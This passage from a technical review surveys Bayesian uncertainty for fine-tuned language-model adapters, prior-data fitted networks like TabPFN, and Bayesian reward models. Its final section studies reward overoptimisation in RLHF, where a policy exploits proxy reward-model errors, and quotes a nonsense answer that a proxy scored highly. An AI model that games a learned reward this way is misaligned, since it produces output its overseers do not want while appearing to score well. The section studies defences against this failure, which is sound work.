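| I (constant confidence) | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

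Samplawski and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian methods help most when the training set is small and that all methods converge when it is large. This holds against the point estimate, but temperature scaling had the lowest log loss of any method tested at the two smallest sizes, and the posteriors overtook it only at 2,558 examples. The constant confidence had an even lower log loss at the two smallest sizes, so no method's confidence there did much to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

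BLoB looks better on other measures. With 160 examples, its accuracy was 73.9%, compared with 71.7% for the point estimate. Temperature scaling can't raise the point estimate's accuracy, because it doesn't change which of two options the model picks. BLoB also had a lower Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities) than temperature scaling at every size except the largest.

The convergence may not be due to the amount of data alone. Every run had the same number of training steps, so the adapter was trained on the smallest dataset for 125 passes and on the largest for only two. Confidence has less time to grow over fewer passes, so a point estimate trained for two passes on 640 examples might also have been less overconfident.

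Temperature scaling had an advantage in this test because it used 30,164 labelled examples to fit one number, the temperature. Anyone with that many labels would do better to train on them, but temperature scaling also works with far fewer. On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, fitting the temperature on 500 held-out examples cut log loss from 0.35 to 0.22, the same as BLoB's. On SLAKE, a set of yes-or-no questions about medical scans, 355 examples cut it from 0.98 to 0.27, compared with 0.28 for BLoB.

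Temperature scaling also reduced overconfidence on noisy scans. Samplawski and colleagues added random noise to the pixels of the SLAKE images and measured how uncertain each method was about the questions it got wrong. At the strongest noise, the point estimates remained confident in their mistakes, while BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB, Laplace-LoRA and temperature scaling were much less confident.

Temperature scaling also needs only one pass through the model per prediction, while most of the posteriors in the benchmark needed ten. Samplawski and colleagues therefore advise people who mainly want a well-calibrated classifier to collect a validation set and fit a temperature. They also criticise the usual tests in this field, because fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the hard science questions raised its accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. On such data, a Bayesian adapter does little more than recalibrate a model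 that already answered most of the questions correctly.

### A newer posterior and unfamiliar subjects

Lin and colleagues' method makes both A and B random. For each, it learns a distribution over a small matrix, plus the projections that expand it to full size. A normalising flow, an invertible function with trainable parameters, gives that distribution a more flexible shape than a Gaussian. If the distribution shrinks to a point, the method becomes ordinary LoRA. The table shows the results for Llama 2 on the 640-example version of Winogrande.

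| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 68.0% | 30.8% | 2.75 |
| Temperature scaling | 67.0% | 12.8% | 0.68 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 66.9% | 7.8% | 0.66 |
| BLoB | 69.1% | 9.4% | 0.63 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 70.9% | 4.9% | 0.79 |

The new method has the best ECE but a worse log loss than giving two answers equal probability would get. This can happen if the model makes a few mistakes with extreme confidence, which hardly change a bin's average but greatly increase log loss. Across the six question sets compared, the method had the lowest ECE on two, one by 0.01 percentage points, and the lowest log loss on four, by 0.01 or 0.02. Lin and colleagues also trained with label smoothing, which replaces each training label with a slightly less certain one. Label smoothing reduces overconfidence by itself, so the posterior may not account for all of the improvement.

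The results on unfamiliar subjects are more favourable. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on OpenBookQA and tested it on other science questions, which are a small shift from the training data, and on questions from four more distant subjects. The figures are ECE in percent.

| Test questions | MAP | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA | BLoB | Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science | 15.8 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
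| Hard science | 22.2 | 9.4 | 5.5 | 9.6 | 8.1 |
| Computer science | 34.2 | 16.4 | 14.5 | 12.6 | 11.1 |
| Engineering | 38.4 | 16.1 | 12.8 | 22.3 | 20.4 |
| Law | 35.2 | 22.7 | 23.9 | 25.3 | 16.5 |
| Health | 34.2 | 17.4 | 17.6 | 16.4 | 12.9 |

Laplace-LoRA was best on the small shifts and on engineering, and the new method was best on the other three subjects. Lin and colleagues explain that a correction fitted after training becomes less accurate when the questions change a lot. That is plausible, but temperature scaling's results varied by about five points between runs, which is as large as most of the gaps. Even the new method's log loss on law, 1.42, is slightly worse than the 1.39 that a model gets by giving each of the four options 25%. Samplawski and colleagues ran a similar test with the smallest Qwen3 model, and BLoB was only slightly ahead of temperature scaling. On physics, BLoB's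 log loss was 1.38 and temperature scaling's was 1.41.

The new method took 1.2 times as long as ordinary LoRA to train and 2.8 times as long to make predictions with four samples. Merging the average adapter into the model avoids the slower predictions but returns to plug-in prediction.

### What one temperature cannot do

Temperature scaling applies the same temperature to every input. If a fine-tuned model gives two answers the same scores, they get the same confidence at any temperature, even if one question resembles the training data and the other doesn't. Applying a temperature to an ensemble's averaged prediction has a similar limit, because averaging has already combined uncertainty from noise in the data with uncertainty from lack of knowledge.

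Heiss and colleagues address this with the two constants mentioned in the coin section. Suppose M adapters or networks give an input the scores f₁, …, f_M, with mean f̄. Their method, JUCAL, predicts

p(y | x) = (1/M) Σₘ softmax( [f̄ + c₂(fₘ − f̄)] / c₁ )

The constant c₁ is a temperature for each model's own prediction, and c₂ stretches or shrinks the disagreement between models.

Take two adapters and two questions with two options each. On question 1, both adapters give the first option a score of 1. On question 2, one adapter gives the first option a score of 3 and the other gives it −1. The table shows the probability of the first option.

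| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Average with T = 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Average with T = 2 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Two constants, c₁ = 0.5 and c₂ = 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The two constants can make the model more confident where the adapters agree and less confident where they disagree, whereas a single temperature raises or lowers confidence in both cases. This is useful because nobody sets the amount of disagreement in an ensemble deliberately. Heiss and colleagues point out that it depends on choices such as the batch size, the weight decay and whether each member sees the whole training set.

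The method was tested on predictions from fine-tuned language models on six text classification tasks. An ensemble of five models with two constants could have a lower log loss than a temperature-scaled ensemble of up to 50 models. The constants come from held-out data, so they may be wrong for inputs very unlike that data. If all the models agree on an input, one of the constants, c₂, has no effect.

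### Choosing which examples to label

Disagreement is more useful when a person has to decide what to do next. In active learning, for example, a learner chooses which unlabelled examples to have labelled. With a point estimate, a common rule is to pick the inputs whose predictions have the highest entropy. But a prediction may have high entropy because the label is a matter of chance, and then the model learns little from it.

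Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), which Neil Houlsby and colleagues proposed in 2011, scores an input by the mutual information between its label and the parameters:

BALD(x) = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

This is the epistemic term from the coin example. The two hospital patients had the same averaged prediction and therefore the same entropy, but BALD gives a higher score to the patient for whom the settings gave different predictions.

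Samplawski and colleagues compared point estimates and Bayesian methods for choosing which examples to label, using questions that show the graph of a function and ask which of four formulas produced it. They started with ten labelled examples. In each round they trained a new adapter from scratch, scored 1,000 random examples from the unlabelled pool, and added the ten with the highest scores to the training set. They scored examples by entropy for the point estimates and by BALD for the Bayesian methods. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA had better log loss than the point estimates. ScalaBL did especially well, while BLoB was only about as good as Monte Carlo dropout, which it had beaten easily on Winogrande.

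The researchers consider this a stronger case for adapter posteriors than the usual calibration tests. However, the methods differed in which examples they chose and in how they made predictions from them. The better log loss could come from averaging over a posterior when there is little data, which also helped on the small Winogrande sets, rather than from choosing better examples. Training every method on the same chosen examples would separate the two effects.

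Scoring examples one at a time can also select redundant ones. Ten nearly identical questions may all have high BALD scores, even though once the first is labeled, the other nine add almost nothing. Avoiding this requires predicting all ten labels jointly, just as forecasting ten coin tosses requires more than the probability of the next one.

The posterior also helped when a model learned from several data sets in turn. Duffield and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter for Llama 2 on one book after another. With ordinary training, the model's loss on the first book rose as it learned the later ones. When they used a Laplace approximation to the posterior from each book as the prior for the next, the loss on the earlier books stayed low. A point estimate can't do this because it doesn't record which weights the earlier books had determined and which they had not.

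### One good adapter or several

On Winogrande, an ensemble of ten adapters did much worse than BLoB, which describes the region around a single adapter. This is surprising because ensembles are usually among the best methods for networks trained from scratch. It may be because the adapters all share the same frozen model and tend to make the same confident mistakes.

Dold, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference*, dispute the conclusion that one region is enough. They trained several adapters for a 7-billion-weight Qwen model from different random starts. The training loss peaked midway along the straight line between two adapters, but they could train curved paths with a much lower peak. Averaging predictions along suitably flexible curves matched or beat an ensemble of the adapters at their ends, and using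 more adapters generally improved both methods.

Dold and colleagues give every point on the curve equal weight in their average. Weighting the points by their likelihood, as Bayes' rule requires under an even prior along the curve, made the predictions overconfident and no better than those of a single adapter. They argue that the curve had already been fitted to the training data, so these weights would count the data twice. They also chose a model of moderate size because larger ones answer these benchmark questions so confidently that little epistemic uncertainty remains to measure.

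### Recognising unfamiliar text

Duffield and colleagues tested whether a posterior could be used to detect when a language model was reading something unfamiliar. They fine-tuned Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights, on science textbooks, training the whole last attention layer (218 million weights) rather than a small adapter. The posterior came from ten copies trained in parallel with added noise, the modified ensemble described in the previous section. They then had the models fill in the missing last word of 100 scientific statements, first in English and then in Samoan.

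AUROC here is the chance that a random Samoan statement gets a higher uncertainty than a random English one. It was 0.80 for the entropy of the point estimate's predictions, 0.90 for the entropy of the averaged predictions, and 0.95 for the epistemic part of that entropy alone. But the point estimate was better at the original task, with a log loss of 4.20 on the English statements against 4.4 for the posterior.

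This test is small, and a simple language detector would also separate Samoan from English. It is useful because it isolates epistemic uncertainty, since predicting the next word is uncertain in any language. A single long chain of samples gave no such improvement. Duffield and colleagues suspect that the chain stayed near one solution, which fits the view of Dold and colleagues that different solutions matter. The comparison also lacked an ordinary ensemble without noise, so the improvement may come more from the ten separate training runs than from sampling. Sommer and Rügamer cite this language-model result in their case for sampling.

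### Free-form answers

Nearly all of these results are for questions with a few fixed answers. For free text, Lin and colleagues measured how well their adapted Llama 2 predicted each next word or word fragment in Wikipedia articles. Averaging two samples gave a log loss of 1.66, compared with 1.75 for the point estimate and 1.77 with temperature scaling. On worked solutions to mathematics problems, the log loss of a model with 14 billion weights fell from 2.17 to 0.51, while temperature scaling lowered it only to 1.96. But the share of correct final answers rose only from 49.8% to 51.1%, and for a larger model from 61.8% to 61.9%.

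Scoring the next word of a text that somebody else wrote is easier than judging an answer the model writes itself. Suppose two sampled adapters are equally probable. One writes "drug X, 5 mg" and the other writes "drug Y, 50 mg", but the second would also write 50 mg if the text already said drug X. The posterior predictive for the whole answer gives each of the two answers a probability of one half. But if a program averages the adapters' probabilities with equal weights at every word, a quarter of its answers will be "drug X, 50 mg", which neither adapter would write on its own. To avoid this, the program has to reweight the adapters after each word by the probability each gave that word, or write each answer with a single adapter.

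Mutual information is also harder to interpret. If one adapter always answers "Canberra" and the other always answers "It is Canberra", the mutual information for the first word is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two adapters, even though they agree on the fact. Entropy has the same problem, because a model may spread its probability over several phrasings of the same answer. Measuring uncertainty about facts would require grouping answers by meaning before comparing them, and the result would depend on the grouping.

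However the answers are grouped, low disagreement between sampled adapters is weak evidence that a free-form answer is true, because the posterior covers only the adapter and not the frozen weights. If the pretrained model has learned a false date and the correct date is absent from the fine-tuning data, every sampled adapter may produce the false date with the same confidence. The epistemic uncertainty would then be close to zero.

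## A network trained to output the posterior prediction

The methods described so far start again with every new data set. A prior-data fitted network does most of the computation in advance, during training. The trained network reads a whole data set together with a new input, and outputs an approximation to the posterior predictive distribution in one pass. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method. Researchers call the general approach amortized inference, because the computation spent on one training run is spread over any number of later data sets.

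### Training on simulated data sets

The training data are artificial. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a task from the prior, such as one coin's chance of heads or the weights of one small random network.
2. Simulate a data set from that task and hide some of its outcomes.
3. Let a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, predict the hidden outcomes from the visible examples.
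4. Change the transformer's weights slightly to reduce the log loss of those predictions.

After the network has trained on millions of simulated data sets, its weights stay fixed. To use it on real data, one gives it the labelled examples and a new input.

Training minimises the average of −log q(y | x, D) over the simulated cases, where q(y | x, D) is the network's prediction. Among cases with the same visible data D and the same input x, the hidden outcomes come from many different tasks, and each task appears in proportion to its prior probability times the probability that it produces D. Those proportions are the posterior over tasks, so the hidden outcomes follow the posterior predictive distribution p(y | x, D). Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so the best possible network outputs the posterior predictive for every data set that the prior can produce.

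Suppose we simulate coins whose chances of heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1, toss each one four times, and train a network to predict the fourth toss from the first three. When the first three are all heads, the fourth is heads 80% of the time, as with the mint's coins. If the network predicts heads with probability q in these cases, its average log loss is −0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 4/5. The network is never shown a coin's chance of heads, and training it doesn't require computing a posterior.

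The method requires only a prior that a computer can simulate. Sampling methods such as HMC need a formula for the posterior density, up to a constant, and variational inference needs a similar one. A simulator can be any program, so the prior can include choices that people usually make by hand. One of the 2021 priors drew a random network architecture and then its weights, and the trained transformer's predictions averaged over both.

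### What the network averages over

The transformer's weights are a point estimate, since gradient descent on log loss finds a single setting. Yet after three heads, the ideal network gives a probability of 0.8 that the next toss is heads, whereas maximum likelihood applied to the coin gives 1.0. The predictions differ because three tosses leave the coin's bias very uncertain, and training averages over that bias. The weights, by contrast, are fit to millions of simulated data sets.

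Asking which unknowns a method averages over is therefore more useful than asking whether it is Bayesian. Bayesian adapters for language models average over possible adapter weights but keep the pretrained weights fixed. A prior-data fitted network averages over possible tasks, using one fixed setting of its own weights.

The argument about the loss describes the best possible predictor, which a particular network may be unable to represent. Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted*, trained the original architecture on simulated coins and found that it failed. After seeing only heads, it made the same prediction however many there were. A transformer combines its examples by taking weighted averages, and this one ignored their order, so three identical examples gave the same average as thirty.

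Such a network has to predict the same probability of heads after every run of heads, however long. Under a uniform prior, with between 1 and 100 tosses, the best single value is about 0.88. The correct probability is 0.67 after one head and 0.99 after a hundred. The second version of TabPFN, described below, works around the problem by adding random noise to its inputs so that no two examples are identical.

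### Tables of data

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues first tested the method on Gaussian processes, models of smooth functions whose posterior predictive has an exact formula. The network's averages and intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and got closer with training on more simulated data sets.

They also tested it on small real tables, with 30 labelled rows each and two equally common classes. The network had an ECE of 0.025, compared with 0.066 for XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, and 0.089 for a Bayesian neural network fitted by variational inference. It also ranked first at separating the two classes, so the low ECE didn't come from uninformative predictions. The network took 13 seconds for all the tables together, while tuning and fitting XGBoost took about 21 hours.

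TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues published in 2023 and extended in 2025, is the best-known network of this kind. Its prior generates tables from random graphs of cause and effect. Each node's value is a function of other nodes' values plus noise, and the columns of the table are the values at randomly chosen nodes. According to the 2025 position paper, on tables of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN predicted better after five seconds than any competitor did after four hours of tuning.

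Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) set a new record on TabArena, a benchmark of real tables. In November 2026, Amazon's model ranked first among single models on the same benchmark, and Kong (2026), in *Mitra-v2*, attributes the model's improvement to a wider mix of simulated training data, which amounts to a better prior. *TabBioMed* (2026) compared 23 models on 94 biomedical tables. Pretrained networks predicted best as a family, but tree-based models and tuned ordinary networks often did better when prediction time or training compute was limited.

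Müller, Reuter and colleagues predict that prior-data fitted networks will dominate most applications of Bayesian prediction. They argue that computing power is growing faster than the supply of real data in many fields, and that simulated data never run out. Several of them helped to create the method, and they acknowledge that it works best on small data sets, that it is slow when many new inputs need predictions, and that it is often unclear which real data sets resemble the simulated ones. They don't expect it to replace ordinary training for very large problems such as language modelling.

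### Three sources of error

Good results on benchmarks don't show how close a network's output is to the posterior predictive it is supposed to approximate. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, measured this directly. They compare the network with a forecaster who knows the true task, and split the network's extra log loss into three parts:

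- **Context error** is the loss that even the exact posterior predictive incurs, because a limited data set leaves the task uncertain. For the coin with three heads, it is the 0.08 nats of mutual information calculated earlier.
- **Amortization error** is the average KL divergence from the exact posterior predictive to the network's output. If the network outputs 0.88 after three heads instead of 0.8, this costs 0.026 nats.
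- **Prior error** arises because real tasks differ from simulated ones. If every real coin is fair, an output of 0.8 costs 0.22 nats more than the true probability, however well the network approximates its own posterior.

Training affects only the amortization error. Measuring that error requires the exact posterior predictive or a close approximation. Nobody can compute either for the priors of current table models because, for example, their random graphs contain hidden nodes and their simulators discard some of the tables they generate. Hülskamp and colleagues therefore used a simpler prior, in which a small random network with four inputs and independent standard normal priors on its weights generates yes-or-no labels. In one version the inputs were normally distributed. In the other they came from the simulator of TabICL, an open table model, so that the columns had realistic correlations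 and mixed types.

They trained networks with the TabICLv2 architecture on this prior. For the reference, they sampled the small network's weights separately for each test data set, using 24 chains and keeping 1,000 samples from each. Each chain started from a trained network. The reference stopped improving after about twelve chains.

The trained networks' log loss was very close to the reference's, though still higher, for data sets of 4 to 4,096 examples. Both were well calibrated on average once there were at least 64 examples. Good calibration doesn't imply closeness to the posterior predictive, however. With 4,096 examples, the largest network's prediction lay outside the range of all 24 chains' predictions for more than a third of the inputs, and its divergence from the pooled reference was 5.5 times that of a single chain. These differences are too large to be sampling noise.

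Most of the error came from a small share of the inputs. With at least 1,024 examples, the worst tenth of inputs accounted for more than 80% of it. Networks trained mostly on small data sets did worse on large ones, and vice versa.

Hülskamp and colleagues also multiplied the normally distributed inputs by 1.5, 2 or 3, which made the scaled inputs rare in the training simulations. They did not change the small network that generated the labels, so its exact posterior was still the right target. The gap between the transformer and the reference grew with the multiplier when there were at least 64 examples. This is expected when training minimizes an average loss, because rare inputs contribute little to it.

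The chains used as the reference also have errors. In a version of the experiment with numerical outcomes, they became too spread out on large data sets with little noise, and the transformer made better predictions.

### Disagreement between trained networks

The same study trained several networks from different random starts, on different simulated data sets. The loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of data sets, as expected. But disagreement between the networks levelled off after about 10,000 data sets. From there, the share of real test rows on which two small TabICLv2 networks gave different answers fell only from 9.1% to 7.6%. Larger networks disagreed less, but disagreement fell slowly with size. Being able to simulate unlimited data therefore doesn't make every training run produce the same predictions.

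Averaging the networks' predictions removes the part of the amortization error on which they differ. That part equals the gap between their mean log loss and the log loss of their averaged prediction, so one can measure it on simulated data without a reference posterior. The gap does not measure errors that all the networks share. For example, if every network outputs 0.88 after any run of heads, the gap on those runs is zero even though the predictions are wrong.

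The next table shows how much three ways of averaging reduce log loss on 30 real tabular classification datasets with up to 1,000 labelled rows. Each method has a different baseline. The ensemble is compared with its average member, the variational method with its own mean weights, and the sampling method with the ensemble, because its chains start from the ensemble's members.

| Weights per network | Ensemble | Variational, 64 samples | Sampling around the ensemble |
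|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 3.1% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| 2 million | 2.9% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 7.5 million | 2.7% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 9 million | 1.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

With up to 10,000 rows, the ensemble's advantage was similar, but the variational method's advantage disappeared. As with the fine-tuned adapters in the study by Dold and colleagues, the differences between separate training runs matter more than the region around a single run's solution.

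Hülskamp and colleagues then trained eight full-size networks with 27.5 million weights each, using about a quarter of the official number of training steps. On 170 other classification tables, the ensemble's log loss was 0.8% lower than its average member's after each of the three stages of training. On TabArena, the ensemble performed about as well as the official TabICLv2 model. It trained in 0.37 times the time, but used three times as much computation for training and eight times as much per prediction. The gain from ensembling is consistent but small, and most of it comes from the first four networks.

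Networks disagreed more on real tables outside the range of the prior, such as those with thousands of columns. The median disagreement on these tables was about four times as large as on familiar kinds of tables. High disagreement could serve as a rough warning that the simulations don't cover a table, although low disagreement doesn't guarantee that they do.

Researchers disagree about whether this averaging addresses the right uncertainty. According to Hülskamp and colleagues, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (Fortini, Ng and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "category error" to look for uncertainty in the transformer's weights, because the user's question is about the task. Hülskamp and colleagues reply that uncertainty about the weights and uncertainty about the task are separate, and that a user faces both. They are right that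 both affect predictions, but averaging several transformers doesn't replace measuring how much uncertainty about the task remains given the data.

### Recovering a posterior

The network usually outputs a single predictive distribution for each input, with no posterior over parameters to inspect. An ideal network outputs nearly the same number for the two coins compared earlier, even though one was tossed three times and the other a hundred times. That number doesn't show how firm either prediction is.

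The network still contains this information, and one can get it by adding an invented toss to the data, running the network again and seeing how far the prediction moves. One can get joint predictions the same way, by adding one invented outcome at a time.

The martingale posterior, which Simeone and Romano review, is built from repeated predictions. One draws the next outcome from the prediction, adds it to the data, predicts again, and continues for thousands of steps. For the coin, the share of heads settles at some value. Repeating the process gives a different value each time, and if the predictor is exact, these values follow the posterior, which is Beta(4, 1) after three heads. Any errors in the network's predictions carry over to the result.

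Fortini and colleagues avoid the long simulations by proving that, with enough data, the prediction such a process would settle on is approximately normally distributed, with a variance that measures epistemic uncertainty. When they applied this to TabPFN, the intervals' coverage came close to the stated level as the tables grew. Epistemic uncertainty was highest where examples were sparse, and aleatoric uncertainty dominated where the classes overlapped.

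One can also train the network to output the posterior of each parameter. Parnell, Inger and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fitting Bayesian stable isotope mixing models in under a second*, for a model that ecologists use to estimate animals' diets from chemical traces. On simulated animals with known diets, the network was 3% to 4% less accurate than sampling under the usual assumptions about errors. Its 95% intervals contained the true share of each food 96% to 97% of the time. Each fit took less than a second, compared with 18 minutes or more for sampling. The researchers could therefore refit one data set under 3,600 combinations of assumptions in about an hour, which would have taken about 190 days with sampling.

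But the network gives a separate posterior for each quantity, without the correlations between them, so it can't give an interval for the combined share of two foods or for the difference between two groups of animals. The user still needs sampling for those intervals.

### Limits of the simulated prior

On tasks drawn from its prior, a network can at best match the exact posterior predictive, so its predictions on real data depend on how well the simulator resembles the real world. More real data may not make up for a bad simulator. *SelectPFN* (2026), a paper on choosing relevant columns, cites a proof by Melnychuk and colleagues that the simulated prior's influence need not fade as the data set grows, whereas it does fade in models that the Bernstein-von Mises theorem covers.

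A network can also predict better than its prior allows. Müller, Reuter and colleagues trained a network only on sine waves and sloping straight lines, then gave it data from a sine wave on a slight slope. It fitted the sloping wave, even though its prior ruled that function out and an exact posterior would have put weight only on pure sine waves and straight lines. Neural networks sometimes generalise in this way, but nothing in the training loss makes it reliable.

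The diet model had mixed results when the data broke its assumptions. In one simulated design with 251 animals, heavy-tailed measurement errors widened the gap between the network and sampling from 4% to 13%, while in another design the gap stayed below 5% under every disturbance. Biased inputs made both methods' intervals too narrow because both relied on the same wrong model. Parnell and colleagues advise using the network to explore many models, then confirming the final one by sampling if it fits the data poorly or the conclusions depend on small differences.

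## Acting on a learned reward

In most of the cases so far, the choice of test inputs didn't depend on the model's predictions. A system that acts on predictions looks for the option with the highest predicted value, so the predictions it relies on are more likely than average to be too high. Developers of language models face this problem when they train on a reward model, which is a learned measure of what people prefer.

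### Reward models and how systems use them

To collect training data for a reward model, developers ask people to compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model r gives each answer a score, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns a difference in scores into the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂:

p(y₁ preferred | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

A score difference of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. The model is a logistic regression on score differences. Developers usually fit it by maximum likelihood, which gives a point estimate with one score per answer.

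The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers and a program returns the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training changes the language model so that it writes higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Researchers measure the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the new distribution of answers and the original one. For best-of-n this is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 8.4 nats when n is 12,500.

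### Why more search can give worse answers

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns et al., 2024) gives an extreme example from RLHF. When asked for a company that gives back to the community, a heavily trained model produced a long string of phrases such as "ensure quality and quality and ensure compliance". The reward model used in training scored this answer 7.1, while a larger reward model, which stood in for human judgement, scored it −0.9.

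An invented example shows how a few errors can have this effect. Suppose the true rewards of ordinary answers follow a standard normal distribution, and the reward model scores those answers perfectly. One answer in 1,000 is nonsense with a true reward of −2, but the reward model scores it 5.

| Answers per prompt (n) | Chance that at least one is nonsense | Average score of the chosen answer | Average true reward |
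|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.57 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.75 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.35 | −0.07 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 5.00 | −2.00 |

A long enough search will nearly always find an answer that the reward model misjudges, even if it is right about 99.9% of answers. As the search continues, the true reward can rise and then fall, which is called overoptimisation. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, both to label the comparisons that trained smaller "proxy" reward models and to grade the answers optimised against them. The gold reward at first grew like the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off or fell. In their RLHF runs, a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold reward for a given divergence.

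Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the amount of training data. If K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons, the gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

The log M term arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M draws from a normal distribution is at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. In tests with a gold model of 70 billion weights, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. If K is not the limit, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion.

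In their mathematical model, this ceiling holds for any way of using the comparisons, so keeping a posterior over reward models can't raise it. But the mathematical model treats the rewards of different answers as independent, so it leaves out a reward model's ability to generalise from one answer to similar ones.

### A safe answer and an uncertain one

Suppose a posterior over reward models gives answer A a mean reward of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and answer B a mean of 1.2 with a standard deviation of 1.0. An agent that uses only the means as point estimates picks B. A common cautious rule subtracts half the variance from each mean, which gives 1.0 − 0.005 = 0.995 for A and 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.70 for B, so an agent following it picks A.

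Averaging over the posterior does not by itself produce this caution. B's average reward is 1.2, so someone who wants the highest average reward picks B, just as they would with the point estimate. If the posterior is right and the two rewards are independent, B has a 58% probability of being the better answer.

One reason to choose A anyway is that a very bad answer may do more harm than a very good one does good, and B has a 12% chance of a reward below zero while A has almost none. The other is that the mean may be too high. With the right prior, a posterior mean is not too high on average, even for answers that a search has selected. Suppose that true rewards follow a standard normal distribution and that each score adds an independent error with the same distribution. The highest-scoring of 100 answers then has an average score of 3.55 and an average true reward of 1.77. The posterior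 mean given a score s is s/2, which also averages 1.77. In the nonsense example, a prior that allowed for nonsense would already lower the posterior mean for those answers. Nobody has such a prior for language, and in practice the "posterior mean" is often just the trained network's score, so a penalty on variance serves as a rough correction.

### When averaging favours uncertain answers

Some ways of averaging make matters worse. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from the usual RLHF objective, which is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model π₀. For a known reward r, the best new model is

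π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

This looks like Bayes' rule. The original model is the prior over answers, and exp(r/β) is the likelihood that an answer is "optimal". A standard way to handle an uncertain reward is to average this likelihood. If r is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the average is exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), the same as for a reward known to be

μ + σ²/(2β)

Uncertainty raises the effective reward because the exponential curves upward. At β = 1, a reward of 1.2 has a likelihood weight of 3.3. Rewards of 0.2 and 2.2 also average 1.2, but their weights are 1.2 and 9.0, which average 5.1.

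To get caution, Hahami and colleagues change the decision rule. They imagine an adversary who may replace the posterior over rewards with a worse distribution, at a cost of β times the KL divergence between the two. Lowering the mean of a normal distribution by δ costs βδ²/(2σ²), so the adversary's best choice is δ = σ²/β, and the effective reward becomes

μ − σ²/(2β)

For answer B at β = 1, the adversary lowers the mean from 1.2 to 0.2 and pays 0.5, which gives 0.70.

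| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 1.0 | 1.2 | B |
| Averaged "optimality", β = 1 | 1.005 | 1.70 | B |
| Adversary, β = 1 | 0.995 | 0.70 | A |
| Adversary, β = 10 | 1.00 | 1.15 | B |

The result is correct, but the bonus for uncertainty comes from the exponential likelihood, not from averaging in general. Averaging the RLHF objective itself over the posterior replaces r with μ, with neither a bonus nor a penalty, because the KL term doesn't involve the reward. Also, exp(r/β) can be a probability only if r is never positive, which rules out a normal distribution for r. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the interpretation is informal in that case.

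The penalty equals half the variance only if the distribution is normal, β = 1, and the same β sets both the KL penalty on the language model and the penalty on the adversary. Hahami and colleagues use one β for simplicity, though the first penalty concerns how far the model may drift and the second how much to distrust the reward. In the example, the cautious rule switches from A to B once β exceeds about 2.5. The variance must also be calibrated, since doubling the standard deviation quadruples the penalty. The paper has no experiments.

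Ensembles of reward models are already used with two rules that are limits of the adversarial rule. When β is very large, the adversarial rule gives the mean of the members' scores, and when β is near zero, it gives the lowest score. For values of β in between, the normal formula can subtract too much when the scores are not normal. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer at 2 and the other two at −1. At β = 0.25, subtracting the variance term gives −1.8, which is lower than any of the ten scores, while the exact adversarial rule gives −0.6. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few models. With five, its typical relative error is 71% even if the scores are normal.

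### Whether penalties help

Yang and colleagues ran an early test of a Bayesian penalty. The language model had 1.4 billion weights, the proxy reward model 70 million and the gold model 7 billion. They fine-tuned the proxy with a LoRA adapter, computed a Laplace posterior over the adapter, and reduced each score by a multiple of either its standard deviation or its variance. They sampled 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts.

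With the point estimate, the gold reward began to fall when n was large. The penalised scores did considerably better, with perhaps a slight advantage for the variance version. An ensemble of separately trained proxies also did much better than a single one, and adding Laplace penalties to the ensemble helped further. Yang and colleagues plot these gains as curves but don't give numbers. The Laplace distribution of each reward is centred on the point estimate's score, so averaging alone would have selected the same answers, and the improvement over the point estimate came from the penalty.

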